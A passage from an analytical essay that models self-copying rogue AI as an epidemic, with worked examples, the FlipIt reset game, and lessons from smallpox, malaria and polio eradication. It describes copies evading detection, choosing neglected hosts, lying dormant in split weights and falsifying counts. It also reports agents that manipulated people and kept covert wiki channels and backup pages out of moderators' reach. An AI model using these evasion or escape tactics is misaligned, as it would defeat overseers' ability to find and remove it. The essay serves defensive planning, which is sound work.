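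Forbidding hunters to copy themselves would remove the largest risk, and defenders could still search the public internet quickly. Since 2013, a single computer with a fast connection has been able to scan nearly all of the 4.3 billion older-style internet addresses in under an hour. The main advantage of a self-copying hunter is that it can reach machines inside private networks that an outside scanner can't detect. But the owners of those networks can run a scanner inside them, and governments could require them to do so during an outbreak.

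## What changes when the copies can plan?

A self-copying AI might change its own code to evade detection, as Hajime's author did by hand, and might do so before the defenders act. A biological virus doesn't anticipate the people trying to stop it, so this is the most serious objection to the comparison with disease. *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics* (Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh, 2015) also distinguishes malware from disease on the grounds that whoever controls malware can foresee the defenders' response and adapt to it. The paper considers human attackers, but a capable AI copy could do this itself.

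### What planning could change in the model

The worked example uses a fixed rate of attempts per day. A copy that could plan might hold back while defenders were alert and copy itself quickly when they weren't, so its average rate over a month would be a poor predictor of its rate the following week.

A copy's survival depends partly on how visible it is. A rash appears whether or not a doctor is in the room, but a copy that expected to be watched might behave differently. A detector that works well in tests may therefore do worse in a real outbreak.

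Copies could also choose their hosts. Suppose a fifth of owners take 40 days to remove a copy and the rest take 2.5 days. Copies that land at random survive ten days on average, which gives the R of 2 in the worked example. If the copies could tell the owners apart and went only to the slow owners' machines, R would be 8 until those machines ran out.

Diseases respond to control measures only through selection, which takes generations. A copy that can plan could respond within hours and tell the others. The security company CovertSwarm reports that, in the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed a message channel its agents shared, and the agents built another within days. The blogger struct suspects in *Root Cause* that the prospect of arrest would deter AI agents less than it deters people. Strong defences might still discourage a copy that weighs its chances, because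 a failed attempt could expose it.

People might help the copies, knowingly or not. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes an AI that pays for its own hardware or runs at the expense of someone who doesn't know it is there. Copies could also persuade people to help. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the security think tank IST, reports that a Claude agent used social engineering, which means manipulating people, during cyber tests that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted. If R were 0.8 and one copy in four persuaded somebody to start another, R would rise to 1.05.

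Some researchers doubt that today's agents plan in any meaningful sense. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, argues that a model's written reasoning is more likely to be a rationalisation after the fact, built from familiar stories in its training data. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's agents did what their training rewarded, in a test environment with very lax security. These are good reasons not to read motives into the agents' logs, but in the epidemic model, R changes if copies behave differently after defenders act, whatever the explanation.

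### Why early success would prove less

Suppose defenders introduce a new clean-up method and follow 200 copies, which leave 160 successors. They estimate R at 0.8, and if rates are constant, as in the worked example, the true value probably lies between about 0.63 and 0.97. This would be good evidence that the method could end a disease outbreak, but the copies may not have started resisting yet. If they respond to the method and their average survival rises from four days to seven, R becomes 1.4. More data from before the response would only have made the defenders more confident in the estimate of 0.8.

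Laboratory experiments so far don't show how well copies can avoid removal, because the copies had no reason to try. If researchers add active defenders to these experiments, they should also tell the models about them, though the results would apply only to the defences tested.

In a real outbreak, defenders should re-estimate R after every new measure, using only copies that started after it took effect. If a measure works at first but stops working within a generation or two, the copies are probably responding to it.

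### The price of hiding

A copy that resists removal by trying to stay hidden usually can't copy itself as fast. In the worked example, a copy makes five attempts a day for ten days, for a total of 50. Suppose these attempts are what expose it, and one in 50 leads to its removal. If the copy cut back to one attempt a day, it would survive for 50 days and still make 50 attempts. R would still be 2, but the population would take 35 days to double instead of seven. Slowing down raises R only if it also makes each attempt harder to detect.

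| | Fast | Slow | Slow and less conspicuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Attempts that lead to removal | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 |
| Average survival | 10 days | 50 days | 200 days |
| R | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Doubling time | 7 days | 35 days | 20 days |
| Average time from one copy to 1,000 | 69 days | 345 days | 197 days |
| R if owners also rebuild every machine at random times, every 20 days on average | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

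The less conspicuous copies have four times the R of the fast ones, but they take about four months longer to reach a thousand copies. Defenders can use that time to patch machines if they know they need to.

Routine rebuilding, in the last row, removes copies that nobody has noticed. It works best against slow copies, because they have made few new copies by the time it happens. Fast copies would still multiply, so defenders would need detection as well. The calculation assumes that owners rebuild every machine. If owners never rebuilt some machines, copies that could choose their hosts would move to those.

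Human attackers already face a trade-off between spreading quickly and staying hidden. The spying program Regin ran from at least 2008 until its discovery in 2014. The designers of Stuxnet, which attacked the software controlling centrifuges, worried that it had spread too little and released a version that spread faster. Defenders found Stuxnet after it had spread beyond its target.

Eshghi and colleagues worked out the attacker's best strategy mathematically. In their model, the attacker directly controls a small, fixed group of machines. When one of these contacts a clean machine, it can install either an aggressive version of the malware, which spreads further but produces traffic that defenders can see, or a passive version, which does damage but doesn't spread and stays hidden. The best strategy is to install only the aggressive version up to a certain moment and only the passive one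 after that. This holds even if the defenders restrict traffic as the malware becomes more visible.

Defenders facing such a strategy could see spread steadily decline and wrongly conclude that their measures were working. The model's assumptions favor the attacker, though, since its defenders have no patches and can't tell which machines are infected.

### FlipIt, a game of secret takeovers

Rebuilding machines without waiting for an alarm is also the main defence in *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), a game devised for this kind of opponent. An attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password, a computer or a whole network. Either player can take control at any time by making a move. Moves are secret, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving.

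In the simplest version, each player has a button and a light. Pressing the button takes control, and the light flashes if the other player had control. A player gains one point for each second in control and loses one point for each press. Over a long game, the score is averaged over time, so it equals the share of time in control minus the average number of presses per second.

The defender's move is a reset, such as reinstalling a computer's software or changing a password. Suppose a break-in is worthwhile for the attacker only if it yields more than three days of control. The attacker's best response then depends on when the resets happen and what the attacker can learn about them.

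| Defender's resets | Attacker's best response | Time the attacker is in control | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 days, on a schedule the attacker has learned | Break in just after each reset | Nearly 100% | 0.70 |
| At random, every 10 days on average | Break in about every 11 days | 61% | 0.33 |
| The same, but the attacker can see each reset | Break in just after each reset | Nearly 100% | 0.70 |
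| Every 2 days on average, fixed or random | Don't play | 0% | 0 |

A fixed reset schedule is a poor defence against an attacker who can learn it. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that if the next reset is equally likely at any moment, knowing when the last one happened gives the attacker no advantage. In the example, random timing reduces the attacker's share of time in control from nearly all to 61 per cent, with no more resets. In their experiments, defenders did even better if they waited a fixed time after each reset before the random interval began, which avoids wasting resets on a machine that is probably still clean.

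Randomness doesn't help if the attacker can easily detect each reset. Someone with a stolen password, for example, can discover that it has changed by trying to log in. Copies that checked on one another would soon notice that one was missing.

Frequent resets work even against copies that can plan. In the example, once resets come more often than every three days on average, a break-in loses the attacker more than it gains, and an attacker that can work this out gives up. The defender has to be able to tolerate the downtime. If each reset takes the machine out of service for an hour, resetting every two days loses about 2 per cent of its time. Resetting this often is practical for a virtual server, which its owner can rebuild automatically from a clean image, but hardly for a home TV box.

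FlipIt fits a population of copies imperfectly because it has only one resource. A copy on a neighbouring machine may easily retake a machine that the defender has just reset, particularly if the original flaw is still open. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, which is closer to a real network. FlipIt's attacker also wants lasting control, but a copy that needs a machine for only an hour, to start another copy, loses little if the defender resets that machine two days later.

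### Messages and shared weaknesses

Copies that plan together usually have to communicate, and defenders may be able to see the messages. Eshghi and colleagues leave coordination between infected machines out of their model for this reason, and because timing errors can disrupt such plans. Seeing the messages helps only if somebody acts on them, as OpenAI's repeated warnings before the Hugging Face incident showed. Copies of the same model may also need few messages, since they could independently reach the same decision from the same information.

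The similarity between copies also helps defenders. If the copies run an open-weight model, defenders can run the same model in an isolated laboratory and test how it responds to a planned measure. The copies may also share a weakness, such as a decoy that always fools them or a bug in the software that runs the model.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies and a fix has a 90 per cent chance of working on any one of them. If the copies differ enough for the outcomes to be independent, about 100 will survive and can multiply again. If they are identical in every way that matters, the fix has a 90 per cent chance of removing all 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of removing none. The fix removes 900 copies on average in both cases, but it has a realistic chance of ending the outbreak in one step only if the copies are identical.

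Real copies would fall between these extremes. Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour, since the same Qwen model refused to copy itself in some of Air and colleagues' runs and went ahead in others. Copies also run on different machines and accumulate different notes.

A fix that depends on a shared weakness may work only once, because the surviving copies can learn from it. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that defenders who discover an intruder often hide the discovery so that the intruder doesn't change its approach. By the same reasoning, defenders should prepare the fix in a laboratory and then use it everywhere at once, instead of trying it on one infected machine after another. Preparation takes time, though, and waiting is too risky if the copies double every few hours.

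Defenders can use AI for much of this work. They will usually have more computing power than the copies, as well as legal access to the machines and no need to hide. But they have to protect many machines, while the copies only have to find the neglected ones. Better models help both sides, and it isn't clear which they help more.

### Where the epidemic model stops being useful

These replies are least convincing against an AI much more capable than the people pursuing it, the kind that usually appears in fiction about escaped AI. In one scenario, the AI escapes unnoticed, keeps working with the copies still inside its developer, and stirs up conflict between the United States and China to weaken its opponents. In another, governments try to lock down the internet but mainly disable the companies that obey. The reproduction number hardly matters in both scenarios, because the AI succeeds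 through deception and timing. In a third, weaker AIs escape first, countries tighten their defences in response, and rogue AI becomes one problem among many. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how capable the first AI to escape is and whether anyone notices.

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) lists four types: breaking into systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and insider infiltration. Sourbut warns that people who don't distinguish them may overreact to some and underreact to others. In October 2026, Sourbut judged that the first two had happened and that the others were still hypothetical, though perhaps near. The most alarming scenarios combine the two hypothetical types with abilities nobody has demonstrated, so they are better for finding weak points in a plan than for judging how likely a disaster is. Such scenarios may become real soon,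 since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, ABC News reports.

The epidemic model should remain a good guide as long as copies adapt to each machine they attack but not to the defence as a whole. Guan and colleagues' worm adapted in this way, and defenders could still have measured its average success rate and planned around it.

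The epidemic model becomes unreliable once copies can notice a control measure and change their behaviour faster than defenders can measure R again. In the worked example, a new estimate of R takes at least one generation, or ten days, while copies that shared information might respond within hours. Defenders would then do better with a model of conflict such as FlipIt, in which they choose a measure by considering the opponent's best response to it. Whether copies can adapt faster than defenders depends on the defenders as well as on the AI, so a fairly modest AI could do so against an organisation that takes months to change its methods.

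A still more capable AI could falsify the records defenders use to count copies, so the defenders would no longer know whether the population was growing.

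## Could a rogue AI population be eradicated, or would it become endemic?

Eradication means that the defences can stop for good, so it depends on knowing when the last copy has gone. Defenders can't know this if they can't trust their count of the copies. Health authorities have eradicated only two diseases, smallpox in people and rinderpest in cattle, and have so far failed with several others.

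### What makes a disease eradicable

According to Dowdle, eradication is most feasible when there is an effective way to interrupt transmission, a practical test can detect any infection that could spread, and the germ can live and multiply only in humans. A campaign also needs political commitment from beginning to end. In 1993 an international task force assessed more than 80 diseases and judged only six eradicable.

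Smallpox met every condition for eradication. One dose of vaccine protected people for years, the rash was easy to recognise, no animal carried the virus, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War.

Rinderpest, which the world's animal health authorities declared eradicated in 2011, was a slightly harder case because buffalo and wildebeest could catch the virus as well as cattle. It died out among these wild animals once vets had vaccinated enough of the cattle nearby. One dose of vaccine protected an animal for life, and a later version didn't need refrigeration. Dowdle doesn't treat a second host as an absolute barrier to eradication if defenders have effective tools.

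The WHO launched a campaign against malaria in 1955 that relied on drugs and on spraying houses with DDT. It abandoned the campaign in 1969, by which time many mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, some parasites had become resistant to the main drug, and donors had lost interest. Sri Lanka recorded 17 cases in 1963, then cut back its spraying, and had more than half a million cases in 1969.

Polio is hard to detect, since only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghanistan had 42 wild polio cases by late October, twice as many as in all of 2025. Afghan officials attribute the rise to refugees returning from Pakistan, the only other country where wild polio is still endemic. Pakistan held four national vaccination campaigns in 2026 and had only six cases by early October, but the virus persists in one north-western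 province, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026).

Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, has come even closer to eradication without any vaccine or medicine. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) counts ten human cases in 2025, compared with about 3.5 million a year in 1986. But *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* reports that infections in animals, mostly dogs, have delayed the campaign since 2012. Cameroon eliminated the worm in 1997, which the WHO certified in 2007. The Carter Center (2025) reports that it came back from neighbouring Chad about six years ago, and in 2025 Cameroon found 445 infected animals. Animals are now the main source of the disease, although dogs mattered little when millions of people had it.

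### How rogue AI scores

| | Tool | Test | Reservoirs | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | One-dose vaccine | Visible rash | None in nature | Strong to the end |
| Rinderpest | One-dose vaccine | Visible illness, blood tests | Wild animals, but only with infected cattle nearby | Strong to the end |
| Malaria | Drugs and insecticides, weakened by resistance | Misses many carriers | Dormant parasites in the liver | Collapsed in the 1960s |
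| Polio | Vaccine, in several doses | Most infections cause no symptoms | Few | Long-lasting, but conflict interrupts vaccination |
| Guinea worm | Health education and safe water | Visible worm, after about a year | Dogs and other animals | Long-lasting |
| Rogue AI | Wiping works, but gives no immunity | Unreliable | Stored weights, almost anywhere | Doubtful once the harm is small |

Rogue AI best meets the first criterion for eradication. Wiping a machine and rebuilding it from a clean image usually works more reliably than treating malaria with a drug. But defenders need access to the machine, and they have no equivalent of a vaccine that protects it for life.

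Detection is much weaker, even when the evidence is in public view. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents working on a web research task used a dormant German programming wiki to exchange answers. They weren't copying themselves or hiding. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a moderator noticed their messages on 2 June and removed them as spam. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, and that nobody discovered what the edits were until late August.

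Political commitment would probably be strong during a crisis and weaker afterwards. Many owners left Conficker on their computers after it stopped doing much harm. Some people would also want the copies to survive, an obstacle that smallpox campaigners didn't face. A criminal whose copies bring in money, for example, has a reason to restart them.

### Where the copies could come back from

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has a file from which a copy could start. Most of these people use the file legitimately, so governments would find it hard to justify ordering them to delete it, and such an order probably wouldn't work. If 10,000 people had the file and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of deleting it, an average of ten files would remain. The chance that none remained would be about 1 in 22,000.

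The backups that defenders rely on for recovery can bring a rogue AI back. A company that restores its servers from a backup made during the outbreak may also restore a copy of the AI. The company can use an older backup, but it then loses any data saved since. Machines that were switched off or disconnected during the clean-up can also reintroduce a copy when somebody reconnects them, and they still have the flaws that other owners have since patched.

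A copy might also lie dormant. One species of malaria parasite can stay in the liver for months or years, where ordinary blood tests don't detect it, and then cause the disease again. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes how a capable AI could similarly split its weights among many household devices and leave behind a small program that followed the news. When governments appeared to be relaxing their emergency measures, the program would reassemble the model and start it with a prompt written in advance. A model running across scattered devices might be very slow, and the AI would first need access to a great many of them, so this would take a more capable AI than those in today's experiments.

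The agents on the German wiki took a much simpler precaution. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup pages with names beginning with ZZZ. Their activity stopped on 22 June, and there was one more burst of edits at the start of July.

People could also bring a copy back. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI might persuade a curious hobbyist to run its code again. A government might keep copies and mislead other countries about what it was doing with them. The Soviet Union proposed the smallpox eradication campaign, supplied much of the vaccine and openly kept a stock of the virus for research, but it secretly produced the virus as a weapon.

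Officially, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have kept smallpox virus since the 1980s. Laboratory stocks have been hard to secure. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer in Birmingham died of smallpox that had escaped from a university laboratory. In 2014, staff at a US government research campus found forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. Canadian researchers have built a related virus, horsepox, from DNA they ordered by post, so destroying every stock would no longer rule out smallpox's return.

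Dowdle uses a separate word, extinction, for a germ that no longer exists even in laboratories, and gives no example of it. Eradication doesn't require extinction, and smallpox counts as eradicated because the remaining stocks are few and guarded. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026) indicates that the polio programme is preparing for the same situation with a scheme to certify the facilities that keep the virus. A similar scheme could work for a model whose weights only a few companies held. It couldn't work for a model that anybody can download, because defenders would have to stay ready for new copies indefinitely. They could achieve at most elimination, in one region or network after another.

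### Proving that none are left

The WHO waited two years after the last natural case of smallpox before certifying that the disease was gone. Since one case usually led to the next within about two or three weeks, a chain of infection would have had to pass through dozens of people unnoticed to last that long.

Guinea worm shows how much searching eradication takes. National programmes offer cash rewards for reports of the disease, and in 2025 they investigated more than a million reports, nearly all within 24 hours. That is more than 1,400 reports for every infection they found in a person or an animal. The WHO can declare the worm eradicated only after every country has been certified free of it, including countries that have never had it.

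Inspectors might look for rogue AI by checking machines at random. If they check n machines with a perfect test and find no copies, they can be about 95 per cent sure that no more than 3/n of all machines have one. If they check a million machines out of a billion and find nothing, there could still be 3,000 copies, or 6,000 if the test detects only half of them. Copies that choose their hosts would probably also be concentrated on machines whose owners refuse inspections.

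Waiting is also less informative, because a stored file has no generation time. Suppose each dormant file has a 1 per cent chance per year of starting a copy that defenders would notice. If there are 100 such files, the chance that defenders notice nothing for two years is about 13 per cent. If there are ten, it is 82 per cent, so two years without a detection would hardly be evidence that no dormant files exist.

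Defenders against rogue AI should expect to keep funding detection and response even after a successful eradication campaign. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Sustaining a Polio-free World* argues that countries will need to do this long after the last case of polio. Rogue AI would be much more likely than polio to return.

### The level at which copies settle

If defenders don't eliminate the copies, their number may settle at an endemic level. In the worked example, each copy starts 0.2 others a day while all hosts are open, and copies end at a rate of 0.1 a day, so R0 is 2. Suppose that a host becomes open again as soon as its copy ends. Once a share i of hosts are running copies, only the remaining 1 − i are open, and each copy starts 0.2 × (1 − i) others a day. The number of copies stops changing when:

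0.2 × (1 − i) = 0.1

This gives an i of one half. For any R0 above one, the condition is R0 × (1 − i) = 1, so the endemic level is:

i = 1 − 1/R0

The IBM researchers' simplest model of computer viruses gave the same level. This level also equals the share of hosts that defenders would have had to protect in advance to prevent an outbreak, because growth stops once that share is unavailable to new copies, whether the hosts are patched or already running a copy.

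Reducing R0 lowers the endemic level most when R0 is already low. Cutting it from 10 to 5 lowers the level only from 90 to 80 per cent of hosts, while cutting it from 2 to 1.2 lowers the level from 50 to 17 per cent. A campaign may therefore be close to success even when it seems to have achieved little.

Temporary protection also greatly reduces the endemic level. Suppose each host stays protected for an average of 90 days after losing a copy, until somebody discovers a new flaw. With an R0 of 2, half of all hosts are still unavailable to new copies at any time, but nine tenths of those are protected and only a tenth are running copies. The endemic level therefore falls from 50 to 5 per cent.

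The formula is better at explaining why copies can persist than at predicting how many there will be, since real computer viruses settled at much lower levels than it predicts. It also assumes that R0 stays constant, but R0 would change if owners reacted to the outbreak.

In a small experiment, contagious code persisted after researchers stopped introducing it. *EVOMAL* (2026) tested coding agents that save useful pieces of code, called skills, in a library and reuse them. The researchers planted malicious skills, withdrew them after the first round, and replaced half of the library in each round. With the Qwen3 model, the infection rate still rose to 68 per cent, because the agents had copied the malicious code into skills of their own. Faster replacement could turn a declining infection into a lasting one, presumably because infected agents wrote many of the new skills. The experiment ran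 for only five rounds, too few to show that an infection would last indefinitely, but it does show that removing the original source may come too late to end one.

### How many hosts a population needs

An endemic population can die out by chance if it is small enough. Before vaccination, measles regularly died out in English towns of fewer than about 250,000 to 300,000 people, and returned only when somebody brought it back. The statistician Maurice Bartlett called this threshold the critical community size. The threshold is so high because measles leaves people immune, so it needs a steady supply of babies who haven't had it.

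A replicator that can reinfect its hosts needs far fewer of them to persist. In the worked example, suppose half the hosts are running copies and no copies arrive from outside. With ten hosts, all the copies die out by chance after about four months on average. With 20 hosts, this takes almost two years; with 50, more than 300 years; and with 100, more than three million years. There is no sharp threshold, but above a few dozen hosts, defenders can't expect the copies to die out by chance.

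The copies need many more hosts to persist when R0 is close to one. If defenders cut a copy's average survival from ten days to five and a half, R0 falls to 1.1, and even a thousand hosts sustain the copies for only about 14 years on average.

Defenders can also divide the network. If they split 1,000 hosts into 100 isolated groups of ten, the copies should disappear from the last group in just under two years, even with an R0 of 2. The isolation would have to be complete, because even occasional connections would let the copies return to groups they had disappeared from, as travellers brought measles back to places where it had died out.

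When copies help one another, whether they persist depends on how many copies there are as well as how many hosts. In Crawley and Tanaka's example with a threshold of 463 agents, a network with room for only 400 couldn't sustain them. Biologists have studied the same kind of threshold as a way to contain gene-edited species. Defenders therefore have a reason to keep networks small, but the threshold is too uncertain to use as a safety limit.

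### Containing the copies before neutralising them

Because a copy can lie dormant, Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into two stages. Containment deprives the AI of what it needs to operate, such as data centres, network connections and electricity. This stage succeeds if the AI can no longer act freely, even if it survives. Neutralisation then removes the AI before anyone restores these services. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before neutralisation "essentially resets the clock".

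The worked example shows how quickly the population can recover if containment ends too early. Suppose containment reduces R from 2 to 0.8 when there are 1,000 copies. After 60 days, about 50 remain. If governments then lift the measures, there will be 1,000 again after another 30 days. To be 95 per cent sure that every copy has gone, they would have to keep the measures in place for about 166 days, or longer if any copies are dormant.

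People can't live without some of these services for 166 days. Gruetzemacher expects that even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause severe shortages of goods. Global shutdowns could therefore gain time but could hardly last until the end of a clean-up. Measures that people can tolerate for months, such as closing stolen accounts and restricting GPU rental, are more likely to stay in place long enough.

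Gruetzemacher proposes three levels of measures, each justified only when the incident threatens to do about as much harm as the measure itself. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre, the middle level shuts down parts of networks or cloud services, and the most extreme cuts off power and production. Gruetzemacher also suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" so that staff can check them before normal use. The surest remedy would be to leave some measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage has been enormous.

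The framework doesn't cover how to detect an AI or verify that it has gone, although the decision to lift containment depends on both. Governments could partly make up for this by lifting containment in one region at a time and checking whether copies reappear there. This would reveal copies that resume activity as soon as they can, but not ones that wait until containment has been lifted everywhere.

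### When permanent suppression would be tolerable

Nobody has found an endemic population of self-copying AI. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems had shown the ability to persist only in certain laboratory settings. It also said that models couldn't reliably complete key steps of self-replication. That statement is now partly out of date, but the newer successes have also come from laboratories.

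Endemic rogue AI of low capability might resemble today's computer viruses. Gruetzemacher describes a "nuisance rogue" that resists shutdown but is easy to contain, and a swarm of unsophisticated agents that is hard to remove because it is in so many places. Such agents might run scams from neglected servers, and companies would pay for protection as they do now. Some might stop copying themselves, since Air and colleagues note that current systems may lack a lasting motive to replicate. Companies could reduce the number of new escapes by limiting how many agents they run and how much those agents can spend, two of the measures in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

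At high capability, permanent suppression would look more like a military standoff. The remaining copies might own assets through human intermediaries, influence politics or work inside infrastructure that people depend on too heavily to shut down. The best opportunity to remove such an AI comes shortly after it escapes, before it has backup hardware. Gruetzemacher calls this the "self-exfiltration window".

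Suppression is tolerable only if the worst harm a single copy could do is limited. Suppose 1,000 copies persist and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 0.1 per cent a year, or almost 10 per cent over a century. If the chance per copy were one in 10,000, the combined risk would be almost 10 per cent every year, and no reasonable government could accept it.

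That chance could rise even if the number of copies stays the same, because an agent that runs an open-weight model can switch to a better one when somebody publishes it. A population that is only a nuisance may become dangerous within a year, so governments that decide to tolerate rogue copies should reconsider whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears.

### Would the copies become milder?

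Natural selection makes a germ milder only if the harm it does hinders its spread. Diseases therefore don't always become milder with time, though many people believe they do, reasoning that a germ that kills its host loses its home. Smallpox had circulated for many centuries, yet in the twentieth century its more severe form still killed about 30 per cent of unvaccinated patients. When Australia released the myxoma virus to control rabbits in 1950, it killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Milder strains soon took over, but most of them still killed the majority of infected rabbits, and some later strains became more lethal again as the rabbits evolved resistance.

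For rogue AI, this would favour copies that leave the host's owner alone, since owners repair machines that stop working, as they did with the Jerusalem virus. Harming other people, however, may help a copy spread. In the example of copies that pay rent, earnings of €5.50 a day gave an R of 1 and earnings of €8 gave an R of 2. If honest work brought in €5.50 and fraud €8, the honest copies would just replace themselves, while the fraudulent ones would double every generation.

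Attempts to remove the copies also select for those that are hardest to find. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry makes the same argument about pests and self-replicating machines in general. The survivors may therefore be quieter but no less harmful. A copy that can plan might also deliberately behave well for years, so a long quiet period wouldn't prove it was safe.

### Dying out, staying contained or becoming permanent

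The copies will die out permanently only if nearly every condition in the first column of the table holds. They can become endemic if R0 stays above one in a single large group of hosts that defenders can't reach.

| | Dying out | Staying contained | Becoming permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number | R below one everywhere until the last copy ends | R below one in most places, with local outbreaks | R0 above one in at least one large group of hosts, despite the defences |
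| New copies from outside | They stop | They continue, but start only small outbreaks | The population no longer needs them |
| Stored weights | A few known holders, who guard or delete them | Widely available, but restarted copies find few open hosts | Widely available, and restarted copies find many open hosts |
| Hosts | Few, or divided into small isolated groups | Many, but most owners patch or rebuild them | Many neglected or hidden machines |
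| Detection | Finds running and dormant copies | Finds most copies before they have replaced themselves | Misses many copies or finds them too late |
| Adaptation | Copies don't adapt to the defences | Defenders adapt at least as fast as the copies | Copies adapt faster than the defenders |
| Commitment | Lasts until inspectors have verified that no copies remain | Continues indefinitely | Fades, or some countries never take part |
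| Closest precedent | Smallpox | Measles in countries that keep vaccination high | Malaria after 1969 |
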